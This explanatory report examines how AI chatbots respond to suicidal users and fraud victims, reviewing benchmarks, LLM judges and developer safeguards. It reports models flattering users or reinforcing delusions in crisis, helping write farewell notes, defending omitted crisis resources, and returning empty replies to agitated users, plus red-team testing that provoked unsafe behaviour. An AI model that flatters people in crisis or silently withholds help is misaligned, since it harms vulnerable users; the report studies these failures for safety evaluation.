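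Still, a blanket refusal to call for help seems too strict, because some people will tell a chatbot that they have already hurt themselves and then stop replying. A company should call the emergency services without consent only if a trained person has read the conversation, the user's life appears to be in immediate danger, the company knows where they are, and gentler steps have failed or would take too long. It should tell users about this rule before they need it and, if possible, ask for an ambulance or a mental health team, not the police. A supervisor should review each decision afterwards, as 988 centres must. Because these conditions are narrow, the chatbot can truthfully tell users that talking about suicidal thoughts won't by itself lead the company to call the emergency services.

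### Passing a victim to a bank's fraud team

Fraud victims who contact their bank usually want to speak to a person at once, so consent is rarely a problem. But if the customer who sent £4,000 has to explain everything to the chatbot, then to a general call handler and then to a fraud specialist, the bank loses time it could spend tracing the money.

The chatbot should prepare a note that the specialist can read in a few seconds. This one uses invented details for that customer:

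| What the specialist needs | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | Caller posed as our security team. Customer now thinks it was a scam. |
| The payment | £4,000 by bank transfer at 10:40, with the recipient's details from our records |
| What is still at risk | £6,200 in savings. Customer read out one code. No remote access. |
| What the chatbot has done | Paused outgoing payments at 11:52 |
| What the customer needs | Prefers a call on the registered mobile. Upset and blames herself. |
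| What is unknown | Whether the caller has her password |

The chatbot should take the amount, time and recipient from the bank's own records, because a frightened customer may mistype them. It should ask only for what the bank can't see, such as whether the customer gave anyone a code. Without the last row of the note, a specialist might take a missing answer for a no. The customer should see the note too. The specialist can start with "I've read what happened, and I'm going to try to stop the payment" instead of "How can I help?"

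If the customer has also said that they don't want to go on living, that has to come first in the note. The fraud specialist should ask about the customer's safety before discussing the money, and a colleague can work on the payment meanwhile. Details about the customer's health that don't affect their safety should go into the file only with their permission.

Customers reporting fraud in progress should not wait in the same queue as customers asking about overdrafts. The chatbot should state the expected wait and, if nobody answers within about five minutes, offer the fraud team's phone number while keeping the customer's place in the chat. The five-minute limit is a judgement rather than a measured cut-off. If the transfer fails, the case should go to a named team that must call the customer back, because otherwise it may sit in a system that nobody monitors.

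An out-of-hours reply such as "Our team is available from 9am" is dangerous when a fraudster is taking money from the customer's account. A bank that cannot keep fraud staff on duty overnight should at least let the chatbot freeze cards and pause outgoing payments once the customer confirms. The bank can reverse both steps in the morning, so a false alarm would only inconvenience the customer, while a missed case could lose them the rest of their savings. The chatbot should also alert an employee on call and give the customer a reference number with the time of the report, because refund rights can depend on when the customer told the bank.

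### A Korean system for helping police and banks

*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole country's response to scams. Its researchers, who include staff of the Korean National Police Agency, wanted to reduce the delays between a victim's report, the freezing of an account and an investigation. They designed Counter-Scam with 37 experts, including general police officers, criminal investigators and cyber fraud investigators.

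One of four AI agents assesses the situation and decides which of the others should act. A prevention agent warns people about a suspicious call or message and reports malicious links to security teams. If the victim has already paid, an emergency agent summarises their report, picks out details such as account numbers and sends them to the police and banks. An investigation agent looks for links between cases and suggests which laws may apply.

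The researchers tested the tasks that make up this work. They compared two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with smaller models that they had trained on police data and that could run inside a closed police network. Two of the tasks matter most for a handover:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding account numbers | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
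| Summarising an emergency call | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The first row gives F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and have a maximum of 1. For the second row, an LLM judge compared each summary with one written by experts. The larger of two Llama versions was the only one of the four small models that was excellent at finding the account a bank would need to freeze. The other three scored between 0.03 and 0.59, and two of them did worse than both commercial models. All four small models summarised calls worse than both commercial models. They also struggled to extract malicious links, and their best score was 0.54.

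According to the paper's results section, the small models beat the commercial ones on six of the nine tasks, not on all of them as the abstract says. One of those six comparisons, on answering questions about police procedure, was uneven because only the small models could consult the police manuals. The researchers tested the tasks separately on stored data. They did not measure whether banks froze accounts sooner or victims recovered more money, which is what the system is for.

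Still, the results suggest that software can fill in the account number, the amount and the time. The victim or an officer can then check them, since one wrong digit could get a stranger's account frozen. The specialist should get the victim's own words alongside any summary, because a model that scores 0.62 will leave out or distort things, and the specialist would have no other way to notice.

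## How chatbot replies compare with those of trained people

Researchers have compared chatbots with trained people in three ways. A typical chatbot meets about 70% of the criteria clinicians write for a good reply. On tests given to both chatbots and professionals, the better chatbots match or beat many of the professionals. People who read replies from both tend to find the chatbot's more compassionate, even when the other replies come from crisis workers. These results seem to contradict each other because the comparisons measure different skills. In none of them did researchers follow people in distress to see whether chatbots or trained people helped them more.

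### Scoring replies against clinicians' criteria

The most detailed criteria come from DistressBench, a benchmark that Rein and colleagues at the data and testing company Scale AI published in October 2026. It contains 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, grief, psychosis and uncontrolled anger; 299 have one user message and 419 have three to five.

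Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, and a clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own. A reply either meets a criterion or doesn't, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns:

score = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

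Suppose the dog's owner asks for help with the note and a chatbot replies, "That's a lot of goodbyes, and I'm worried you're thinking of ending your life. I'm so sorry it feels this heavy. Let's leave the note for now. I'm here to listen." The criteria and weights below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a possible risk of suicide | 18 | Yes |
| Responds warmly to what the user said | 10 | Yes |
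| Doesn't help with a possible farewell note | 12 | Yes |
| Doesn't lecture | 6 | Yes |
| Gives the 988 number and encourages the user to use it | 20 | No |
| Suggests something that could make the next few minutes safer | 15 | No |
| Says that it isn't a clinician | 4 | No |

The reply scored 46 out of 85, or 54%. Including the 988 number would have raised the score to 78%, while adding just a disclaimer would have raised it to 59%.

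In the real benchmark, three LLM judges decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion. In longer conversations, they score only the last reply. A model's overall score is its average over three attempts at all 718 conversations.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models from ten developers. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. An older Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last with 41.2%. Reference replies that clinicians prepared scored 98.7%. The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

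The criteria fall into seven groups, which the researchers call dimensions:

| Dimension | What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | Say that it can't replace professional care | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| De-escalation | Offer practical steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Actionable resources | Give the right crisis services for the user's location | 70.3% | 86.6% |
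| Identification | Recognise the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassionate engagement | Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Harmless response | Avoid dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Moralisation | Avoid shaming or talking down to the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The paper misprints the median for disclaimers as 83.3% in one sentence. Disclaimers are the least worrying of the weak dimensions. The drafting model included a disclaimer criterion in every list it wrote, and clinicians cut that criterion's share of the weight to about 5%. Leaving disclaimers out would raise each model's score by less than four percentage points and wouldn't change the models' ranking.

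De-escalation matters far more and covers much of what a crisis counsellor does in a conversation, but the median model met fewer than half of the weighted criteria for it. Models came close to full marks where they only had to avoid doing harm, so most of them would score as excellent on a test that checks only for harmful replies.

Models also did little better when the danger was more pressing. They scored 70.0% on average when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it. Clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, so these scores mean that models fell short of what the clinicians wanted by about as much in the most urgent cases as in the rest.

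Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% for conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8% for those about planning suicide, which suggests that a filter was responding to the wrong signs. Rein and colleagues reached the model through a developer service and couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the service was filtering the replies, so users of the Claude app may never have had the problem. The model's successor, Fable 5.1, returned empty messages in 1.7% of attempts. A test that counts refusals as safe would have given these empty messages full marks, although a counsellor who said nothing to an agitated caller would be failing at the job.

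### Recognising a crisis but doing too little

Rein and colleagues' main finding is that models often recognised a crisis but left out a resource that the clinician considered necessary, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. Across all 25 models, 36,337 replies met every criterion for identifying the distress, but 12,824 of these (35.3%) missed at least one criterion for resources. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

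It would be easy to read this as a third of users in crisis being left without help, but the truth is much better. The researchers examined a random sample of 200 of the conversations that fell short:

| What the chatbot offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help during the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route in the last reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service during the conversation | 77.0% |
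| No route that suited the level of danger | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is typical, models offered no way to reach human help in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%), and nothing suited to the danger in about 3%. The most common fault was vague advice, such as suggesting a therapist to someone who needed a crisis line that evening. This is still a problem because someone in despair may not have the energy to work out whom to call.

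Scoring only the last reply makes the gap between chatbots and trained people look larger. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had told the user where to get help earlier but left this out of its final message. That seems a smaller fault than never giving a phone number, because the user can scroll back to find it. But if the user has just revealed a new danger, the chatbot should repeat the number in its latest reply.

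The 35.3% also excludes the attempts, about a third of the total, in which the model missed part of the crisis. Some of those replies may have been good, since the clinicians disagreed over whether a reply has to name the distress or can simply act on it.

An inability to recognise what a good reply needs explains little of what models leave out. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models its own replies that had missed a criterion, each paired with a clinician's reply to the same user that had met it. They asked the model which message was better, then showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. For criteria that made up 85% of the scoring weight lost, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but hadn't chosen it as the better message. It couldn't tell the two apart for criteria that made up only 4%. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations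 defended leaving it out.

Style partly explained the models' choices. They chose the alternative reply 34.0% of the time when it came from another model, compared with 10.4% when it came from the clinician. Telling models what they had left out didn't reliably fix their replies. In a further test, models received their own descriptions of the missing element and wrote a new reply, which met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. Developers who want better replies may still need to decide what a good reply contains before they put much effort into improving detection.

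### Why 98.7% is not a human score

A language model drafted 659 of the 718 reference replies with the criteria in view, and clinicians then revised them. The chatbots answered without seeing any criteria, so the clinicians' 98.7% isn't a measure of how a trained person would score under the same conditions. It does show that a reply can meet almost all of the criteria at once, so the chatbots' lower scores aren't due to criteria that are impossible to meet.

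Nobody knows what a crisis counsellor would score on the same message in the middle of a night shift. The score would surely be lower, given how unevenly staff at Californian hotlines asked about current risk. A typical model's 71.4% could therefore be well below an average counsellor's score or close to it.

Length also affects the ranking. DistressBench gives no credit for brevity, and models that wrote more had more chances to meet a criterion. The correlation between a reply's length and its score on the same conversation was 0.43. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and when the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. That adjustment is probably too severe, because naming a helpline and suggesting a safety step both take words. But somebody in immediate danger may never reach a helpline named in the sixth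 paragraph, and the protocol that Goel and colleagues developed with clinicians keeps crisis replies under about 150 words.

The conversations are in English and the resources are American, so a high score is little evidence that a model would send a user in Leeds to Samaritans. Even the longer conversations are short compared with a real crisis, as nearly all have three user messages, fixed in advance. A separate set of 20 transcripts gives some idea of what can happen later. In these, testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to get Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to behave unsafely, and they succeeded in 18. The most common fault, found in 15 transcripts, was agreeing with or flattering the user during a crisis. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, ordinary users would not see failures at this rate.

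### VERA-MH and the newer tests

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, tests a chatbot over a whole conversation as it develops. A language model plays the user by following one of 100 profiles. Clinicians chose a mix of 30 profiles each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten at no risk. The no-risk profiles help show whether a chatbot raises false alarms. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care.

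An LLM judge then rates the conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious faults in each dimension. The first fault it finds in a dimension determines whether the rating is "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no fault. Developers can see which question a chatbot failed, which helps them more than a score alone.

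Bentley, Van Ark and colleagues applied VERA-MH to ten general models in a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper. Rein and colleagues report that the models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. This agrees with the pattern in DistressBench, although the two tests use different conversations, criteria and judges.

Figures for how well chatbots refer users to help vary widely. Chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the median model earned 70.3% for resources on DistressBench, and no model scored above 30 out of 100 for this on VERA-MH. The same chatbot could get all three results because the measures differ. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation of outside help, while DistressBench gives credit for the particular service or step that a clinician chose for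 the case. VERA-MH also assesses whether the chatbot encourages contact with other people, suggests ways to cope and addresses whatever is stopping the user from seeking help, and one serious fault can decide the rating. A chatbot that only says "please call 988" would get a perfect result in the audit but score poorly on VERA-MH.

VERA-MH evaluates only the text of the reply. It doesn't account for helpline banners or staff who step in behind the scenes, so an app may protect its users better than its model's score suggests. The test also doesn't measure whether the conversation makes anyone feel better, because its designers chose to measure safety rather than effectiveness.

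Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, ran the largest of these tests in August 2026, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions released since May 2024. More than 30 clinical experts, including some from Crisis Text Line, helped define the 14 behaviours it measured. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

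Many of the remaining faults occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped to write farewell notes to relatives, and a chatbot could make the same mistake with the dog's owner. A crisis worker is less likely to make it, partly because people don't usually call crisis lines for help with writing.

Failure rates from such tests don't apply to everyday use, because researchers deliberately choose difficult cases. Stamatis, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash with prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Ash produced potentially harmful content 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. In the audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed only three in which its classifier missed signs of self-harm and its reply offered no crisis resources. The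 two results measure different things, and Slingshot AI staff led the work, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how many users come to harm.

### How well LLM judges agree with clinicians

Nearly all of these scores come from LLM judges, so they can be trusted only as far as the judges agree with clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that agreement for VERA-MH. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Four LLM judges rated the same conversations using the same form. The table compares the result for the main judge, GPT-4o, with the equivalent figures for DistressBench. Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance.

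| Benchmark | Clinicians with one another | LLM judging with the clinicians' majority | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 0.77 | 0.81 | Krippendorff's alpha |
| DistressBench | 0.64 | 0.82 | Cohen's kappa |

LLM judging agrees with the majority verdict of clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other. That doesn't make a model the better clinician, because a majority verdict is easier to agree with than an individual's. On DistressBench, the LLM verdict is the majority vote of a panel of three, chosen as the best of 455 possible panels. To check whether the panel had done well by luck, the researchers chose a panel on some conversations and tested it on others. Average agreement with individual clinicians barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72 or 0.73.

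Averages can hide the most serious errors. When the clinicians' consensus was that a chatbot's behaviour had a high potential for harm, the four VERA-MH judges gave the same rating 77% to 85% of the time. Repeating the test with the same judge wouldn't reveal the ratings it missed, because each judge agreed almost perfectly with itself over five runs. A company that uses a judge's scores to decide whether to release a chatbot should still have clinicians read a sample of the conversations that passed.

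The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, as all three gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. They disagreed most about guidance to human care, where chatbots appear to do worst, so experts are unsure what a good response looks like in that area.

Spring Health employed the clinicians and developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues used an early version with only ten profiles. The simulated users were also too guarded or not guarded enough in most conversations, and clinicians matched the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. This weakens a test of detection, because guarded users are the hardest to recognise. An outside group should repeat the study with the current 100 profiles.

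Agreement between raters seems to depend more on how the question is put than on who answers it. On DistressBench, clinicians gave the same verdict on 89.5% of criteria about resources, which only required them to check whether a reply contained particular content. When Rein and colleagues asked the same clinicians whether they would send the reply to a user, agreement was barely above chance (kappa about 0.05). The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also agreed poorly when they rated replies. A developer can therefore use a benchmark score to judge fairly reliably whether a reply contains what clinicians asked for, but the score is little help in judging whether they would be happy to see it sent.

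The scores also depend on who judges. A second panel, with no judge in common with the first, ranked the 25 models in almost the same order but gave lower scores, with a median of 66.6% instead of 71.4%. A gap of two or three points between models from different studies therefore doesn't show that one is better.

### Models and professionals taking the same test

A fairer comparison gives chatbots and trained people the same questions. The Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a test that trainers use with mental health staff, has 24 remarks from imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies from a helper. The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total difference between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better.

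McBain (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, reports how three models did in mid-2024 and compares them with people who took the test in earlier studies:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| American counsellors after suicide training | 41.0 |
| American doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
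| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced volunteers on a Belgian suicide crisis line | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| American counsellors before the training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

Claude did better than every group of professionals in the comparison, and ChatGPT was about level with the crisis-line volunteers. ChatGPT's ratings of the 48 replies differed from the experts' by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 0.99 for the volunteers. McBain likens Gemini to untrained school staff, but it also scored slightly better than the Italian psychiatrists.

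That last result is a reason to treat the human scores with caution. They come from different countries and from studies up to 27 years older than the models, and a psychiatrist in Italy may have good reasons to disagree with an American panel from the 1990s. The test has also been in circulation since at least 1997, so the models' training data may include discussions of its answers.

All three models rated the replies more favourably than the experts did. On the seven-point scale, ChatGPT's ratings were 0.86 points higher on average, Gemini's 0.73 and Claude's 0.61. ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did. These models are old, and the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the same leniency in an LLM judge would let poor replies through, which is one more reason to check its verdicts against those of clinicians.

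The larger problem is that recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. In DistressBench, Llama 4 Maverick wrote the lowest-scoring replies of all 25 models, yet it was on the three-judge panel that agreed best with clinicians. The SIRI-2 result is good evidence that language models had learned by 2024 what experts consider appropriate, but it doesn't show that they would respond that way to a real person, over many messages, with no list of options to choose from.

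### Why a reply can seem kinder and help less

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of personal experiences and compared AI replies with human ones. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them, including in an experiment where trained crisis responders had written the human replies. They still preferred the AI replies when they knew which ones came from AI.

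However, the participants were onlookers, and someone who needs help may want something else from a reply. The experiments also did not test crisis care, since the accounts included happy experiences as well as painful ones. Crisis workers limited to a single written message lose most of what they rely on, such as tone of voice, silence and the chance to ask another question.

Consider a man who writes: "I lost my job today and I've been sitting outside the house for two hours. I can't go in and tell them." Here are two invented replies:

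> That sounds really hard. Losing a job can shake your sense of who you are, and it makes sense that facing the people you love feels impossible right now. You don't have to have the words yet. Whatever you're feeling is valid, and I'm here with you.

> Two hours is a long time to sit with that alone. Are you having any thoughts of killing yourself? Who's at home, and is there one person you could tell first?

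Many readers would call the first reply more compassionate because it names his feelings at length and asks nothing of him. The second is plainer and includes an uncomfortable question, but it finds out whether he is in danger and could lead him to get help. A reader who is scoring compassion has no reason to give the second reply credit for either of these benefits.

Rein and colleagues found the same split. Several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. Longer replies seem to widen the gap. On the same conversation, a reply's length correlated at 0.40 with its compassion score but only 0.19 with its resources score. Among models that had recognised the crisis, the shortest quarter of replies missed a resource only slightly more often than the longest quarter (36.5% against 33.7%).

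A crisis worker has less time than a chatbot and has a goal for the conversation. Their questions about intent and about who else is at home can seem brisk in writing, even if they sound kind on the phone. Much of a crisis worker's value also comes from being able to consult a supervisor, send help or call the next day.

Warmth is still useful, because people who feel judged stop talking. But if developers choose between versions of a chatbot by asking users which reply they prefer, they may pick a sympathetic version that no longer asks about suicide, without noticing the loss. They should score sympathy and asking about suicide separately, and put more weight on whether the user ended up safer or in contact with someone.

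### Money worries and fraud

Far fewer comparisons exist for money problems. In a 2025 survey of people in the UK who had used webchat, 73% of those who chatted with a member of staff felt that signs of their financial difficulty were noticed, compared with 57% of those who used a chatbot.

A gap of 16 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't prove that staff are better at detecting problems. Firms may pass customers with obvious problems to staff, who then have more to notice. Some customers may assume that a chatbot missed their problem because it carried on with its usual questions. A bank could test this by giving staff and its chatbot the same anonymised messages and counting how many signs of a problem each detects. The chatbot should have one advantage, since it can instantly check the account for missed payments if the bank allows it to.

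No published test appears to put chatbots and trained fraud advisers through the same cases. The scam tests by F-Secure and others measured whether a chatbot warned the user, which is only the first part of an adviser's job. American victims' accounts to AP and FRONTLINE suggest that a chatbot could easily be kinder than some police officers and bank staff, but those officers and staff often had no training in helping victims, or no time to do it.

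A direct test wouldn't be difficult to build. Researchers could send the message about the £4,000 "safe account" to several chatbots and to advisers on a victim support line, without showing either side the criteria. Fraud specialists who didn't know the source of each reply could then check whether it:

- told the user to call the bank at once, on a number they already trusted
- asked or warned about codes, passwords and remote access
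- described the refund rules correctly and promised nothing
- warned about recovery scams
- avoided blaming the user

The specialists would probably agree with one another more than clinicians do, because most of these points are about whether particular content is present and correct, and the DistressBench clinicians agreed best on criteria of that kind. The weights would need more thought. A reply that covers everything but puts the call to the bank last could cost the user the £4,000, while an adviser who says "hang up and ring them now" might save the money and still score poorly for completeness. The researchers should therefore also record how soon each person would have reached the bank after reading the reply.

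## Product changes and the evidence that they reduce harm

A company whose chatbot handles disclosures badly can retrain the model, give it better instructions or change the product around it. Developers have published many test scores for these changes, but much less about what happened to users.

### Retraining on expert guidance

To retrain a model, a developer gives it examples of good and bad replies until it reliably produces good ones, so someone has to decide what a good reply is. For the ChatGPT update of October 2025, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide and self-harm, and those in which the user was unhealthily attached to ChatGPT. It drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal answers, analysed replies, rated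 their safety or advised on the general approach.

OpenAI then compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. An automated grader judged whether the replies followed the guides. The last column gives OpenAI's separate estimate for real conversations.

| Subject | August version passed | October version passed | Failures per 100 | Fall in faulty replies in real use |
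|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 73 → 8 | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 23 → 9 | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 50 → 3 | 80% |

The results are easier to compare as reductions in failures. When the score rose from 77% to 91%, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction. For psychosis, the update removed 89% of failures in the test but only an estimated 65% in real use.

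OpenAI's choice of test conversations may explain part of that gap. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Those models will score low on these tests, and almost any other model will score higher. The 65% is therefore a better guide to the improvement than the rise from 27% to 92%, although OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to find and measure.

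The addendum gives almost the same figures for psychosis (27.3% and 92.6%) and describes them as the share of replies free of content that OpenAI's policies disallow. If this is the same measure, 92% is how often ChatGPT avoided disallowed content, and some of those replies may still have left out things a clinician would want.

Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on psychosis and mania, 52% fewer on suicide and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of verdicts. If each clinician approved half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Their ratings therefore support the claim that ChatGPT improved, but a score of 91% does not mean that any one clinician would approve 91% of replies.

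OpenAI said its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, but the accompanying chart covers users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Peart and colleagues later found that GPT-5.5 met support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations where signs of distress were spread out. A model that is good at refusing dangerous requests can still respond too weakly to users who show distress without making such a request.

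Retraining can also make a model slightly worse at other tasks. The October version answered 44% of a set of factual questions correctly, down from 46%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Both changes are small, but a fraud victim needs correct facts about refunds as much as a kind tone, so a developer who retrains a model to respond better to distress should rerun the fraud tests too.

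Improving a chatbot's written replies does not guarantee better spoken ones. In a 2026 test using difficult invented prompts, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's older voice model replied safely about self-harm 72% of the time, compared with 98% for its replacement, GPT-Live-1. On mental health, the rate rose from 57% to 84%, so the new model still failed 16% of the time.

### Sending risky conversations to a stronger model

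OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

Routing conversations to a reasoning model can only help when the router detects the distress. As an invented example, suppose the fast model fails in 20 of 100 risky conversations and the reasoning model fails in 5. If the router detects 80% of risky conversations, the overall failure rate falls from 20 to 8 in 100. Half of the remaining failures come from conversations the router missed, so even a perfect reasoning model would leave four failures in 100. A company therefore can't rely on a stronger model to make up for a poor detector.

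Switching models can also make users feel rejected if the replies become slower and more formal just after they say they want to die. The new model should receive the whole conversation and keep the same tone.

OpenAI's announcement gave no results for routing, and the October figures don't isolate its effect. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall in faulty replies about suicide to the new model and other safeguards together.

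### Changing the model's instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model, so a company can do it in an afternoon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much difference a system prompt can make. In the test, an older Claude model played characters who bring up suicide or self-harm, which policy experts at Anthropic had designed. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

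| Model | Failures per 100 without the Claude app's instructions | Failures per 100 with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 6 |

For Fable 5.1, the margin of error was 14 percentage points without the instructions and 7 with them. On single messages, the model gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time even without the instructions, so testing only single messages would have missed nearly all of the problem. The instructions slightly increased refusals of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, from none to 0.45%, or about one in 220.

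The main weakness of this approach is that the instructions apply only in the Claude app. A bank that builds its own chatbot on the same model starts with the failure rate of 40 in 100, and has to write and test its own instructions. Most banks will think of overdrafts and lost cards first. Anthropic encourages these developers to add comparable safeguards, but each developer decides whether to do so.

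Instructions don't always fix the problems they address, either. Anthropic's reviewers saw Fable 5.1 sometimes suggest that self-harm works as a way of coping, or endorse a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic added an instruction against the first, which only partly solved these problems. Instructions also go out of date. Those in the Claude app name an eating disorder helpline because an older one has closed, and someone has to notice such closures before users do.

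The Fable 5.1 results are from September 2026. Anthropic has since replaced that model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results are therefore better evidence about system prompts than about the current Claude.

### Filtering replies before the user sees them

An output filter is a separate model or set of rules that checks a chatbot's draft reply and can block it, replace it or make the chatbot try again. The filter protects the user even if the chatbot has misread the conversation or someone's prompts have overridden its usual behaviour.

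A filter that checks only the draft will miss replies whose danger depends on context. For example, it would approve a warm note to the user's sister even if the user had rehomed their dog and called themselves a burden. A filter can also leave the user with no reply, which may explain the empty messages that Rein and colleagues received from Claude Fable 5, mostly in conversations with escalating agitation. The chatbot should replace a blocked reply with a short prepared message that names a source of help and invites the user to go on. Many chatbots also display a reply as they write it, so a filter that checks only the finished text has to delay the reply or delete words that the user has already read.

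Stamatis and colleagues explain that once the classifier in Ash, a mental health chatbot, confirms a suicide risk, the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. This limit avoids treating all of a user's later conversations as an emergency. But if the user returns to the subject after the limit has passed, the closer monitoring resumes only if the classifier detects the risk again.

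Filters suit fraud particularly well where the facts can be checked. A bank can use one to remove any phone number or link in a draft reply that isn't on an approved list. The filter can also block promises such as "you will get your money back", and neither check requires a model to judge how anyone feels.

### Breaks, session limits and settings for teenagers

ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions. This is reasonable because safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and some people talk to a chatbot instead of sleeping or seeing friends. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't report whether people take the break or feel better for it. A reminder based only on session length may appear just after a user has disclosed an assault, so the chatbot should hold it back while dealing with a possible crisis.

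A hard limit has a stronger effect because it stops a spiralling conversation, but it can also do more harm by cutting off someone who is deciding whether to call for help. The user can often open a new chat, where the model starts without the earlier warning signs unless something like OpenAI's safety summaries carries them over. A company that sets a limit should warn the user well ahead, suspend the limit when there are signs of danger and leave the crisis numbers on the screen.

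Companies also have a commercial reason to be slow with such measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out that emotional attachment to a product can make people use it more. It cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. This is a good reason to ask for data on the effects of OpenAI's reminders, though it doesn't show that OpenAI designed them to fail.

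Settings for teenagers change both the model and the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse romantic roleplay, avoid posing as a substitute for real relationships and encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six tests of these rules. It improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, and less on self-harm.

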